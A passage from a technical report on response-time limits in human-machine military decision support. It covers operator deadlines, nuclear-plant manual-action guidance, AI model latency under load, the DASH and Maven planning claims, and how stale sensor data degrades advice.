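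This test would be severe on the invented ship. Suppose the slowest recovery from a single mistake, such as opening the wrong track, takes 15 seconds. Each crew would then have to decide in under 32 seconds to meet the 47-second limit. Crews with a median decision time of 20 seconds and a σ of 0.5 are late only 4 percent of the time, yet six such crews would all pass only about one time in three. The 15-second margin is needed because so few crews take the test. Without it, six crews could all meet the 47-second limit and the true share of late decisions might still be as high as 39 percent.

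NUREG-1852, an older NRC guide from 2007, explains better why a successful demonstration is not enough. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety equipment and of its backups, the NRC required plants to separate or shield such cables. Some plants relied instead on sending operators to work valves and switches by hand. The guide covers these manual actions and distinguishes feasible ones from reliable ones. An action is feasible if at least one randomly chosen crew can complete it in the time available. It is reliable only if there is also enough time to deal with problems the demonstration did not include, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, or a colleague who is uncomfortable in breathing apparatus.

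While drafting a rule that it later abandoned, the NRC looked for a standard margin. The exercise suggested that the time available should be twice the demonstrated time. NUREG-1852 includes this factor of two as an illustration but does not require it, which seems wise, because the right factor depends on how much crews vary. If the demonstrated time is typical, doubling it leaves about 8 percent of responses late when σ is 0.5 and 1 percent when σ is 0.3.

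These margins do not apply to air defence. The NRC regards an action with only tens of minutes available as a hard case, and warns that a pass-or-fail evaluation of a complicated action of this kind may be impossible. The procedure is more useful to a navy than the numbers. It requires designers to calculate the two times separately, have other people check the estimates, time every crew, and automate or redesign if the crews are too slow.

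NRC (2024) guidance on digital control systems covers cases where one software fault disables several safety systems at once. The NRC accepts either an automatic system or an operator as the backup, provided it acts within an acceptable time.

### What drivers can teach

In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah (2025) argue that standards have not kept up with a change in the operator's job. In many automated systems, the operator now mostly watches and occasionally steps in. Researchers have measured these interventions most thoroughly in cars, by asking drivers to take back control from an automated system.

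Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 miles an hour. The car drove itself while the drivers either watched the road or read a magazine, and it occasionally prompted them to take over in non-emergency conditions. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were watching and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. The slowest response, about 25.7 seconds, came in the watching condition and was more than five times the median. Under a lognormal model with a σ of 0.5, fewer than one response in 3,000 should be that slow. The spread assumed for the ship's officers would therefore be too narrow for these drivers.

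Urgency shortens reaction time but can make the response worse. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers needed a mean of about 2.7 seconds to take over. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds decided faster but generally drove worse.

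A navy can learn almost nothing from the drivers' reaction times themselves. Drivers in these studies are ordinary members of the public, and their task is to grasp the wheel and steer or brake. A watch officer is trained and expects to be called on, but must judge what an unseen object is, often after consulting others. Training probably makes military crews' reaction times shorter and more alike, and the harder judgement makes them longer, so nobody can estimate the crews' median from driving data.

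Two findings are more likely to carry over. Practice and competing tasks change response times, so a test on rested officers with a single track on the screen will make the crew look faster than it would be in operation. A short time limit can also produce answers that are on time but wrong, so testers should record whether each decision was correct as well as how long it took.

### What the requirement has to state

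A bare figure such as "47 seconds" leaves too much open. A reviewer whose comments on a draft about manual actions appear in NRC (2008) asked: "Less than 30 minutes from what? Event initiation or event detection/indication?" Another comment asked whether a time in the draft was the minimum that the operator must have or the maximum that the operator may take. For a designer, these are opposite demands. A usable requirement states:

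- when the clock starts and stops, for example from the recommendation's appearance on the screen to the operator's accepting, rejecting or changing it;
- the limit, and how it changes with the speed or distance of the threat;
- the share of cases in which operators must meet it;
- the workload, meaning how many people are on watch, what else they are doing, and how many other tracks need attention;
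- what happens when the time runs out.

When the clock starts can matter as much as how long the limit is. Suppose 12 of the ship's 20 seconds of sensing, computing and launching pass before the recommendation appears. If someone mistakenly starts the 47-second clock at detection, the officer has only 35 seconds left when the recommendation appears, and the share of late decisions rises from 4 to 13 percent.

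A complete requirement for the invented ship might be that, in at least 95 percent of engagements against missiles flying at up to 300 metres a second, the officer answers within 47 seconds of the recommendation appearing. This must hold with the minimum watch on duty and two other tracks awaiting identification. The officers described above would narrowly pass, since 95 percent of their answers come within 46 seconds, but they would fail if the navy required 99 percent. Some researchers also propose a minimum review time, which would set a lower limit on the same interval.

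### When the time runs out

Even a well-chosen limit will sometimes expire without an answer, and the designer has to decide in advance what the system does then. There are four main options:

| On expiry | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, and do nothing | a wrong action would be worse than a missed one | the threat is real and gets through |
| Recompute, and ask again | there is time for a second answer | the new advice interrupts the operator or comes too late |
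| Pass the decision to another person | that person has followed events from the start | the handover uses up the remaining time |
| Act automatically | an unnecessary action does little harm | the machine has misjudged the situation and nobody can undo the result |

Holding is the simplest option, and a system that needs approval does it by default. A designer who chooses it should make sure the operator knows time is running out.

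Cruz and colleagues' preferred remedy, recomputing the advice, requires a first time limit well before the deadline. If the ship's aid recomputed after 20 seconds and took 5 seconds to do so, the operator would have 22 seconds for the new advice. But these officers' median response time is 20 seconds, so half of them would still be thinking when the screen changed, and the interruption would gain nothing if the recommendation stayed the same.

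Handing the decision to a second officer can make a late decision more likely. Suppose the first officer has 25 seconds, the handover takes 5, and the remaining 17 go to a second officer who is just as fast but starts from scratch. The first officer is late 33 percent of the time, and the second is late in 63 percent of the cases handed over, so the decision comes too late in about 21 percent of engagements, compared with 4 percent when one officer has the full 47 seconds. A second officer who has watched from the beginning is a much better backup, although a confusing picture is likely to slow both officers at once.

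The best example of automatic action is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the jet went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover, but it was the system that pulled the jet out. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

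The designers set the system to act at almost the last moment when recovery is still possible, so a pilot who is flying low on purpose rarely triggers it. The pilot can also override it. On airliners, by contrast, collision warnings usually leave the manoeuvre to the crew.

The F-16 system does not show that a ship should fire by itself when its officer is slow. The F-16 only has to avoid the ground, which is fixed and already mapped, while a ship has to work out whether a moving track is hostile. A missile fired by mistake may kill the passengers of an airliner, which is far worse than the few seconds a pilot loses to an unnecessary climb. A closer equivalent on a ship would be for the aid to sound the alarm or point the radar at the track when the limit expires. Either would help if the threat is real and do little harm if it is not, and a person would still decide whether to fire for as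 long as time allowed.

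## How long the machine takes to advise

The officer on the invented ship had 47 seconds because sensing, computing and launching took only 20. If the software takes longer than planned, the officer has that much less time. A response-time standard documents a limit on machine latency and the action that follows if the machine exceeds it. Cruz and colleagues called for such standards but set no figures.

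### From sensor data to the screen

Machine latency has four parts. Data transfer carries the sensor reports to the computer. Fusion combines reports from several sensors into one track. The aid then works out its advice, either by inference, in which a trained model computes an answer from the data, or by search, in which the software compares possible courses of action. Finally, the display shows the result.

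Suppose the ship's aid takes 8 of the 20 seconds, with 5 for search and 1 each for data transfer, fusion and display. Each part can slow down for different reasons. A crowded data link delays transfer. If fusion needs reports from five sensors and each report has a 99 percent chance of arriving on time, fusion has to wait in about 5 percent of cases. Search takes longer when there are more missiles to pair with interceptors. A screen that redraws every 2 seconds adds an average of 1 second, however fast the computer is.

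In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) measured a similar breakdown for a language model. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics processor and had it decide whether a simulated laboratory should keep or reject a sample. An answer that took 45 seconds or more was too late. They sent the processor either 8 or 56 requests at once.

| Mean time for an answer with reasoning | 8 requests | 56 requests |
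|---|---|---|
| Before the request was sent | 0.1 s | 0.7 s |
| From sending to the first word | 2.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Writing the answer | 37.3 s | 77.4 s |
| Total | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Share of answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

Under the heavier load, the processor's total output tripled, but each answer came at about half the speed. Measuring only total output would miss this slowdown. A missile raid would load a shared computer in the same way, because many tracks would need advice at once, so the aid would be slowest when the crew was busiest. A navy should therefore measure the aid's response time under the load of the largest raid it expects.

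As with the officer's limit, the result depends on when the clock starts. In another test, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Barazandeh and colleagues timed answers from when a measurement became available rather than from when the software sent its request. Preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, and this alone made at least 96.5 percent of answers miss a 2.1-second deadline. A supplier who quotes only the model's speed leaves out this delay.

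### Why the slowest cases matter

The ship could use one of two aids. Aid A always takes 8 seconds. Aid B takes 6 seconds in 95 percent of cases and 43 seconds in the rest, for a mean of 7.85 seconds. Aid B is slightly faster on average, but its slow cases leave the officer only 12 seconds. For the officers from the previous section, whose median response time is 20 seconds, about 4 percent of decisions come too late with Aid A and nearly 8 percent with Aid B.

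Both aids would meet an 8-second limit on the mean response time, and also on the 95th percentile, the time within which an aid answers in 95 percent of cases. Aid B would fail the same limit on the 99th percentile. To test an aid against that limit, about 300 timed trials with none over 8 seconds are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 99 percent of answers are on time.

Real models also occasionally take much longer than usual to respond. Haiku's median time with reasoning on was about 2.1 seconds, but its 99th percentile was 8.6 seconds. When the researchers told it to reason harder, the 99th percentile rose to 14.2 seconds and they detected no improvement in its decisions.

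The limit should cover the whole path from data to screen. If each of the four parts meets its own limit 99 percent of the time and the delays are independent, all four do so only 96 percent of the time. Over ten recommendations, an aid that is late 1 percent of the time has almost a 10 percent chance of being late at least once.

Even a 99th-percentile limit doesn't show which cases are late. Barazandeh and colleagues gave Haiku 1,200 new decisions and valued each answer by how much better it was than rejecting the sample, which the laboratory did if no answer came. With a 2.1-second deadline, the late answers were worth about five times as much as the punctual ones. Nearly all the punctual answers involved no reasoning. The answers with the longest reasoning were the most valuable, and none of them arrived in time. Multiplying the share of punctual answers by the average value of an answer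 therefore overstated the benefit of reasoning by a factor of two. Late answers were also worth more in a repeat with 300 decisions.

An air-defence aid could have the same weakness. It might be late in only 1 percent of cases, but those could be the confusing tracks on which the crew most needs advice. Testers should therefore report the share of late answers separately for hard cases.

### Anytime algorithms and when to stop

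Many search programs return nothing until they finish. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) proposed planning with what they called anytime algorithms, which a user can interrupt at any point and still get a result. The result generally improves the longer the algorithm runs. On the ship, an aid that used one would quickly find one workable interceptor and launch time, keep that plan ready, and replace it whenever it found a better one.

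Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (1989), in *Bounded Conditioning*, applied a similar idea to probabilities. Their method gives an upper and a lower bound on a probability and narrows the gap as it computes. The bounds can show when more computing is pointless. For example, if the aid recommends firing when the chance that a track is hostile is above 70 percent, and the bounds are already 80 and 95 percent, further work on the same data can't change the recommendation.

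In most cases, more computing could still improve the answer, so the aid needs a rule for when to stop. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, proposed weighing the benefit of more computation against the harm from acting on a partial result. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989) developed this into the expected value of computation. Under the resulting rule, the aid continues only while the expected gain from more computing exceeds the harm from delay.

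On the ship, delay costs the officer time. If the search takes *t* seconds, the officer has 52 − *t* seconds left. The chances of a good plan below are invented, and the officers are the same as before:

| Search time | Plan is good | Officer answers in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 80% | 95.6% | 76.5% |
| 10 s | 88% | 93.1% | 81.9% |
| 15 s | 91% | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| 20 s | 92% | 82.6% | 76.0% |

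Letting the aid run for 10 seconds instead of 5 is clearly worthwhile. Extending the run from 10 to 15 seconds adds about 2.7 percentage points through better plans but loses about 3.6 through late answers, so the aid should stop at 10. The aid produces its best plan at 20 seconds, but waiting for that plan is slightly worse than taking the first one.

The rule depends on a forecast of how much the plan will improve, which developers have to estimate from earlier runs. It can also stop too soon if it looks only one step ahead, because a search may go 5 seconds without improving the plan and then find a much better one. The harm from delay also changes during an engagement, so if the missile turns out to be faster than expected, the aid should stop earlier.

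### Language models in a world that keeps moving

A language model that reasons before it answers is usually not an anytime algorithm, because its unfinished reasoning may contain no usable answer. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested such models in three games that continue while the model reasons. If no move arrives in time, the game makes a default one, such as keeping a snake moving in the same direction. The researchers measured time in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces, so that the computer's speed would not affect the results.

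One study compared how two models played games: DeepSeek V3, which answered at every step, and DeepSeek R1, which reasoned for longer. Cutting the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 lowered R1's average score from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, R1's snake hit a wall because R1 was following a plan for a position the snake had already left. V3 answered in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Forcing R1 to stop reasoning early gave a score of 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3.

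Training can reduce this problem. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two games. A version trained on games that paused until it answered lost at least 97 percent of its reward when the time per step shrank from 400 tokens to 50. They then trained the model on games that kept running, showed it new positions while it was still reasoning, and gradually tightened the time limit. This version lost 18 percent on the kinds of task it had practised and 31 percent on a kind it had not.

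A third version was trained under a fixed cap, and the software forced it to answer when it reached that cap. It lost 43 percent on the tasks it had trained on, so a forced answer can be usable if the model has trained for it. A good score on tests with no time limit is therefore weak evidence of how an air-defence aid will perform in an engagement.

The best balance between speed and quality differs by task. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, used smaller models and less precise arithmetic to get faster answers. In the fighting game Street Fighter, agents that responded 20 percent faster consistently beat slower ones, although compressing the models too far eventually lost matches. In simulated share trading, small models were fast but often misread the market, and their bad trades cancelled out the advantage of speed. Identifying an airliner is more like the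 trading task, since a quick wrong answer can do great harm.

The best model can also change with the deadline. On sample decisions that Barazandeh and colleagues weighted towards hard cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without reasoning delivered the most value within 2.1 seconds. With 4 seconds or more, the larger Claude Opus 5.5 with a paid option for faster output did best. At its standard speed, Opus took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones.

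### A fast answer first and a slower one to revise it

An aid can run a fast and a slow model together. Wen and colleagues built AgileThinker, in which R1 reasons continuously while V3 chooses each move from the latest position and R1's reasoning so far. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under the tighter time limits, and from 0.88 to 0.50 in the harder games. AgileThinker also beat each model working alone in a test on a real clock, but each step lasted six minutes. The arrangement may suit a ship, but these models were far too slow to use on one.

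Barazandeh and colleagues tried a simpler rule. They requested a fast answer and a reasoned one at the same time, then used the reasoned answer if it arrived in time and the fast one otherwise. In a replay of recorded answers, this did slightly better than the better mode alone and cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. A live trial was inconclusive.

Another option is for the fast model to pass only hard cases to the slow one. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language models in finance, describes this approach for trading. It saves computing but slows the hard cases. If the fast model takes 1 second and the slow one 8, a hard case takes 9 seconds, compared with 8 if both start together. The fast model must also recognise which cases are hard. In the capstone's drone scenario, the aid mistook an armed swarm for a harmless one, so nothing would have prompted it to pass the case on.

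A designer might use a model that can reply only with a fixed label for the first answer. Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026), in *Koa-decision*, limited a model's output to a single token, which kept its response time short and stable. The model sorted users' requests in about half a second with 85.5 percent accuracy, comparable to the best large models they tested. That accuracy may be enough for sorting requests, but an aid that mislabelled one aircraft in seven would be dangerous without further checks.

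The revision must also arrive before the operator has decided. A revision shown 8 seconds after the first answer would reach nearly all of the ship's officers in time, but one shown after 20 seconds would reach only half.

### What the DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has compared machine and human planners in a series of two-week experiments called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams build planning tools and military crews try them. The Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times faster without more mistakes in the first experiment, held in summer 2025.

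The second was about which weapons should strike which targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly 8 seconds, about 400 times as many per minute. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all the AI tools' plans were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather.

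The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), rated the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance." That rating can be true even if some of the software's plans would fail, because people also propose plans that would fail. The account also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time before a proposed correction. At that rate, 300 options would include about 90 invalid ones, and a crew could not check all 300 in the time the machine had saved.

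*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, in September 2025, crews took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The machines took under a minute, and the best tool reached 97 percent. The article also describes the machines as "up to 90% faster", which would put their time at almost two minutes, so the speed figures are only approximate.

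The comparison favoured the machines in several ways. It compared the best of several tools with the crews' overall result. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing documents beforehand so that its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

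The simulation also did not fully include weather. Organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, so the test was poorly suited to finding the kind of sensor error that Claude reported from the second experiment. The published times measure how long it took to produce options. They do not include the time people took to check those options, or the tools' slowest times.

A follow-up in May 2026 came closer to measuring the whole job by linking three tools in sequence, which identified objects, matched weapons to them, and produced courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia said that a task that had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour now took about a fifth of that time or less. This gain is much smaller than 400-fold and probably more realistic, but it is one officer's estimate, and the Air Force was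 still analysing the data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which software timed the crews' process during each trial, but gives no results.

All of these are planning tasks that take people many minutes. These examples show that software can produce options quickly, but not that it can advise reliably on a missile 75 seconds away.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

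The well-known claim that the Maven Smart System let 20 people do work that had once taken 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Probasco writes that roughly 20 people in the corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and is widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

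Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. They studied how the Army built the system, and their report does not define "performance" or compare the two cells' error rates. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps worked in exercises. Twenty years of better satellites and networks may also explain part of the difference. The claim is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but it does not measure how long the machine takes to advise or the quality of decisions.

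Much of the time saved seems to come from the handling of information. Maven highlights images for analysts to review and passes a proposed target from them to the commander and then to the firing unit, work that soldiers otherwise do by hand. This fits with comments by Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026). He praised AI for recognising targets but said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today."

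Army leaders hope Maven will help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people split that work, with only one person on each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That figure does not show how many of the strikes were correct.

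### When the machine misses its own limit

A crew should not have to guess whether the aid is still working. When the aid reaches its response-time limit, the system can do one of three things.

The software can show a precomputed option. Before the watch begins, it works out a response for each likely combination of direction, speed and type of threat, and then only has to look one up. This is fast, but the option may involve an interceptor that the ship has already fired, so the software needs to quickly check what is still available. A precomputed option also helps least against an unexpected threat.

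The machine can show the track, its speed, its IFF reply and the time remaining without giving advice. This avoids suggesting a wrong action, but the officer must do all the reasoning and will probably take longer. Crews therefore need to practise without the aid.

The machine can also show "no recommendation", ideally with the reason, so that the officer doesn't wait for advice that may never come. This works well alongside the plain display. The worst choice is to leave the previous recommendation on the screen unmarked, because the officer may take it for new advice.

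The fallback also affects how much harm a late answer does. Barazandeh and colleagues rescored their results as if the laboratory accepted a sample whenever the model was late, instead of rejecting it. Late answers then did far more harm, because the laboratory would keep bad samples.

The fallback must also appear early enough to be useful. If the ship's search has a limit of 10 seconds, the officer has 42 seconds left when the fallback appears, and about 7 percent of decisions will be late. If the limit is 30 seconds, the officer has 22 seconds left, and the share of late decisions rises to 42 percent. Both percentages assume that officers decide as fast without advice as with it, so the real shares would probably be higher.

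## How advice goes out of date

An aid can meet its response-time standard every time and still give outdated advice, because the standard covers only the machine's own delay. Suppose the invented ship's aid takes its usual 8 seconds, but starts from a radar report that is already 30 seconds old because of a fault in the data link. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 9 kilometres in those 30 seconds, so the advice arrives on time but puts the missile in the wrong place.

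### Three clocks

An observation, the recommendation that follows from it, and the model or database behind both all age separately:

| Age of | Counts from | What resets it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the moment a sensor last saw the object | a new sensor report |
| Recommendation | the moment the aid computed its advice | recomputing |
| Model or database | the newest training data, or the last real check of a record | retraining, or a fresh check |

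The timeout that Cruz and colleagues proposed is limited because recomputing a recommendation does not update the observations behind it. If the link is down when the operator's time runs out, the aid recomputes from the same old track and presents the result as its latest advice. A label such as "updated 2 seconds ago" would correctly describe the recommendation but mislead the operator about the age of the missile's track. The crew of the Gettysburg had a similar problem when old IFF returns stayed on a working screen.

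Data age is measured from the newest observation, so it can make a combination of old and new data look fresher than it is. An aid might combine a radar track from one second ago, a list of airline flights from that morning and a library of radar signals from last year. Its data age would be one second, but it may need the flight list to identify the track as an airliner. A cautious designer would also display the age of the oldest input that could change the advice.

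Databases can also make old information look current. Software often records when someone last edited an entry, which may be long after anyone last looked at the site. If an analyst corrects a spelling mistake in a ten-year-old target record, the edit date becomes today's date, but the information about the site is still ten years old.

### How fast information expires

For a moving object, the error is at most about its speed multiplied by the data age. Dividing the error that a decision can tolerate by the speed gives the expiry time, after which nobody should act on the position without a new check. The speeds and tolerances here are illustrative:

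| Object | Speed (metres a second) | Expiry time, 50 m tolerance | Expiry time, 1 km tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.4 | 36 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Vehicle | 15 | 3.3 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Missile | 300 | 0.17 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

After a few seconds, a report about a vehicle is too old to use for aiming a weapon, but it may still help a patrol choose a road a minute later.

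The first measurement also contains some error, which uses up part of the tolerance. A guide by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, includes a sample position report with a stated horizontal error of 45.3 metres. In the worst case, where the vehicle's movement adds directly to this error, a 50-metre tolerance leaves 4.7 metres for movement, which a vehicle covers in 0.3 seconds.

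Software can extend the expiry time by assuming that the object has kept its last speed and heading, a method called dead reckoning. The error then comes only from changes in motion. For a steady acceleration, it is half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the data age. If the vehicle brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the prediction is 50 metres off after 7.1 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for a fixed position. Dead reckoning helps little when the driver keeps stopping and turning.

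Buildings don't move, but their use can change. If sites change use at a steady rate λ, the chance that a record of age A is wrong is

*P(changed) = 1 − e<sup>−λA</sup>*

Suppose, again for illustration, that 2 percent of sites change use each year. A ten-year-old record then has about an 18 percent chance of being wrong, and a list of 1,000 such records contains about 180 errors. Someone would have to check each site every two and a half years to keep that chance below 5 percent, or every six months to keep it below 1 percent. If war raised the rate to 20 percent a year, the chance would reach 5 percent in three months.

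Applying a single rate to every site is crude, because office blocks change use much more often than dams. The formula is still useful because the risk grows even when the record looks unchanged. US officials' account of the Minab school strike concerns this kind of ageing.

No comparable formula exists for models. An adversary may adopt a new weapon or tactic a week after a model's training ends, or not for years, so retraining on a fixed schedule gives only partial protection.

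### Why more updates can mean older data

Sending updates more often keeps data fresher until the updates start to queue. Engineers study this problem with a measure called the age of information, which is the time since the newest update received was generated.

Kaul, Yates and Gruteser derived the average age for a simple link in 2012, and *The Age of Information* (2016) restates their result:

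*average age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))*

Here μ is the number of updates the link can deliver per second, and ρ is the load, meaning the rate at which the sender produces updates divided by μ. The formula assumes that updates arrive at random, that delivery times vary randomly, and that the link delivers updates in the order they arrive. For a link that can deliver one update a second, the three terms give these ages in seconds:

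| Load | Delivery | Gaps between updates | Queueing | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 10.2 |

When a sender produces nine updates every ten seconds, the receiver's data is almost as old as when it produces one. The data is freshest at a load of about 0.53, where the link is busy slightly more than half the time. An engineer who wants to make full use of an expensive satellite link would choose a much higher load, which would make the data older.

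Several changes reduce the average age. *Age of Information* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that regular gaps between updates or regular delivery times lower it substantially at high load, because they shorten the queue. The link can also send the newest update first. If it abandons the update it is sending whenever a newer one arrives, the queueing term disappears, and the average age at a load of 0.9 drops from 10.2 seconds to 2.1. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015) shows that a link can send updates in the usual order and, by controlling which waiting updates it keeps, match the minimum age that newest-first delivery reaches when updates are very frequent.

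A link can safely discard old position updates, because each new position replaces the previous one. Discarding old orders would be dangerous, because the link could drop "cease fire" when a routine message arrived a moment later. A designer therefore has to sort messages by type before applying the discard rule.

A raid makes queueing worse because many tracks share the link. If the link delivers one update a second and carries 20 tracks, each track gets an update every 20 seconds at best. A vehicle can move 300 metres in that time.

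Deciding more often does not make the data fresher. *Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018) calculates the average age of the data when someone uses them. For a link that delivers updates in order, this average depends on how fast updates arrive and how fast the link handles them, but not on how often the receiver makes decisions. If a radar track changes every 4 seconds and an aid recomputes its advice ten times a second, the aid gives 40 recommendations based on the same observation.

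### Ten seconds of delay at a checkpoint

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces hurriedly fitted thousands of vehicles with Blue Force Tracker, a satellite system that shows friendly units on a map. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012) reports that updates were often as much as five minutes late. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres in that time. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2017) describes the successor system as ten times faster. If the delay shrank by the same factor, a vehicle at that speed could still be up to 450 metres from its mark on the map.

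Users could also mark minefields and roadside bombs on the tracker, but the marks did not change promptly when the danger did. According to StrategyPage, troops who kept finding no bomb where the map showed one began to lose faith in the system. Outdated records can therefore also lead people to ignore correct ones.

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, measured how a much shorter delay affects a person deciding whether to shoot. They worked for Defence R&D Canada, the Canadian defence ministry's research agency, and built the test on a modified commercial shooting game. Participants played a soldier at a checkpoint who had to shoot enemies and spare friends as computer-controlled figures came into view one at a time. The two sides differed in weapon, uniform, way of walking and whether the rifle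 was aimed. Participants in pilot tests had been very reluctant to shoot, so the researchers told the new ones that any enemy who got through would attack an orphanage.

In the first experiment, 24 people did the task with no aid, with a rifle-mounted IFF device whose light turned blue when the rifle pointed at a friend, and with a handheld map that showed friends as blue dots. With either aid, participants shot at a significantly larger share of enemies and a smaller share of friends. The two aids did not differ significantly on either measure.

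The second experiment tested only the map. Another 24 people took part, and the researchers discarded one person's results for poor performance overall. Everyone completed four blocks in the same order:

1. The map showed friends' current positions.
2. The map ran 10 seconds late, and the researchers did not mention it.
3. The map ran 10 seconds late, and the researchers told participants so.
4. The map showed current positions again.

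Participants shot at more than 90 percent of enemies in every block, but they shot at significantly more friends when the map was late. The warning made no significant difference, and performance recovered in the last block.

Bryant and Smith published the error rates only as bars on charts, but their test statistics allow an estimate. In the first experiment, the aids cut the share of friends shot at by roughly 8 percentage points. In the second, the delay raised it by roughly 18 points. The late map may have been worse than no map. The chart for the first experiment ends at 16 percent, so people without an aid shot at no more than 16 percent of friends, while those with a late map must have shot at at least roughly 18 percent. This is only a strong hint, because it compares different people in different experiments, and the second experiment had no block without an aid.

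This probably happened because participants took the absence of a blue dot as evidence of an enemy. A friend who had walked into view still appeared somewhere else on the map. If the friend was walking at 1.4 metres a second, the dot would be 14 metres behind, which is enough to matter when identifying one particular figure.

The most important result for designers is that the warning did not help, but this is also one of the less certain results. With only 23 people, the experiment could have missed an improvement of several percentage points. The warned block always came after the unwarned one, so participants may have kept habits they had just formed. Also, a participant who knows that the map is 10 seconds late still has to work out where everyone is now while a possible enemy approaches.

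The participants, who were agency staff, students and other volunteers, played a simple game with one figure at a time. The researchers called their choice of 10 seconds "somewhat arbitrary", though military exercises had used it as a target for timely updates. Soldiers might do better because of their training, or worse because they would face several figures at once. Bryant and Smith expected real conditions to weaken many of the effects.

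### Delay in missile and air-combat simulators

Much shorter delays matter when objects move faster. Doyal, Penry and colleagues (1998), in *A Demonstration of Delay and Constructive Modeling Effects in Distributed Interactive Simulation*, linked simulators of an air-defence missile and an F-16 fighter. Eight military pilots each flew 16 trials and tried to evade the missile. In half the trials, the researchers delayed messages between the simulators by an extra 100 milliseconds, the most the technical standard allowed for closely interacting objects.

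Among the trials the researchers analysed, the missile destroyed the aircraft in 38 of 52 without the added delay and in none of 53 with it. The average miss distance rose from 30 metres to 86 with the delay, and the simulator counted a kill only within 35 metres. Whether a person or a program launched the missile made no significant difference.

The receiving simulators caused much of the error by ignoring the time stamp on each message and treating every position as current when it arrived. The aircraft began each trial at about 250 metres a second, so a 100-millisecond delay in each direction would account for about 50 of the 56 extra metres. If the simulators had used the time stamps and synchronized their clocks, dead reckoning could have corrected most of this error. Similarly, an aid that receives tracks over a data link can't correct for the delay or show it to the operator if it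 ignores the time of observation.

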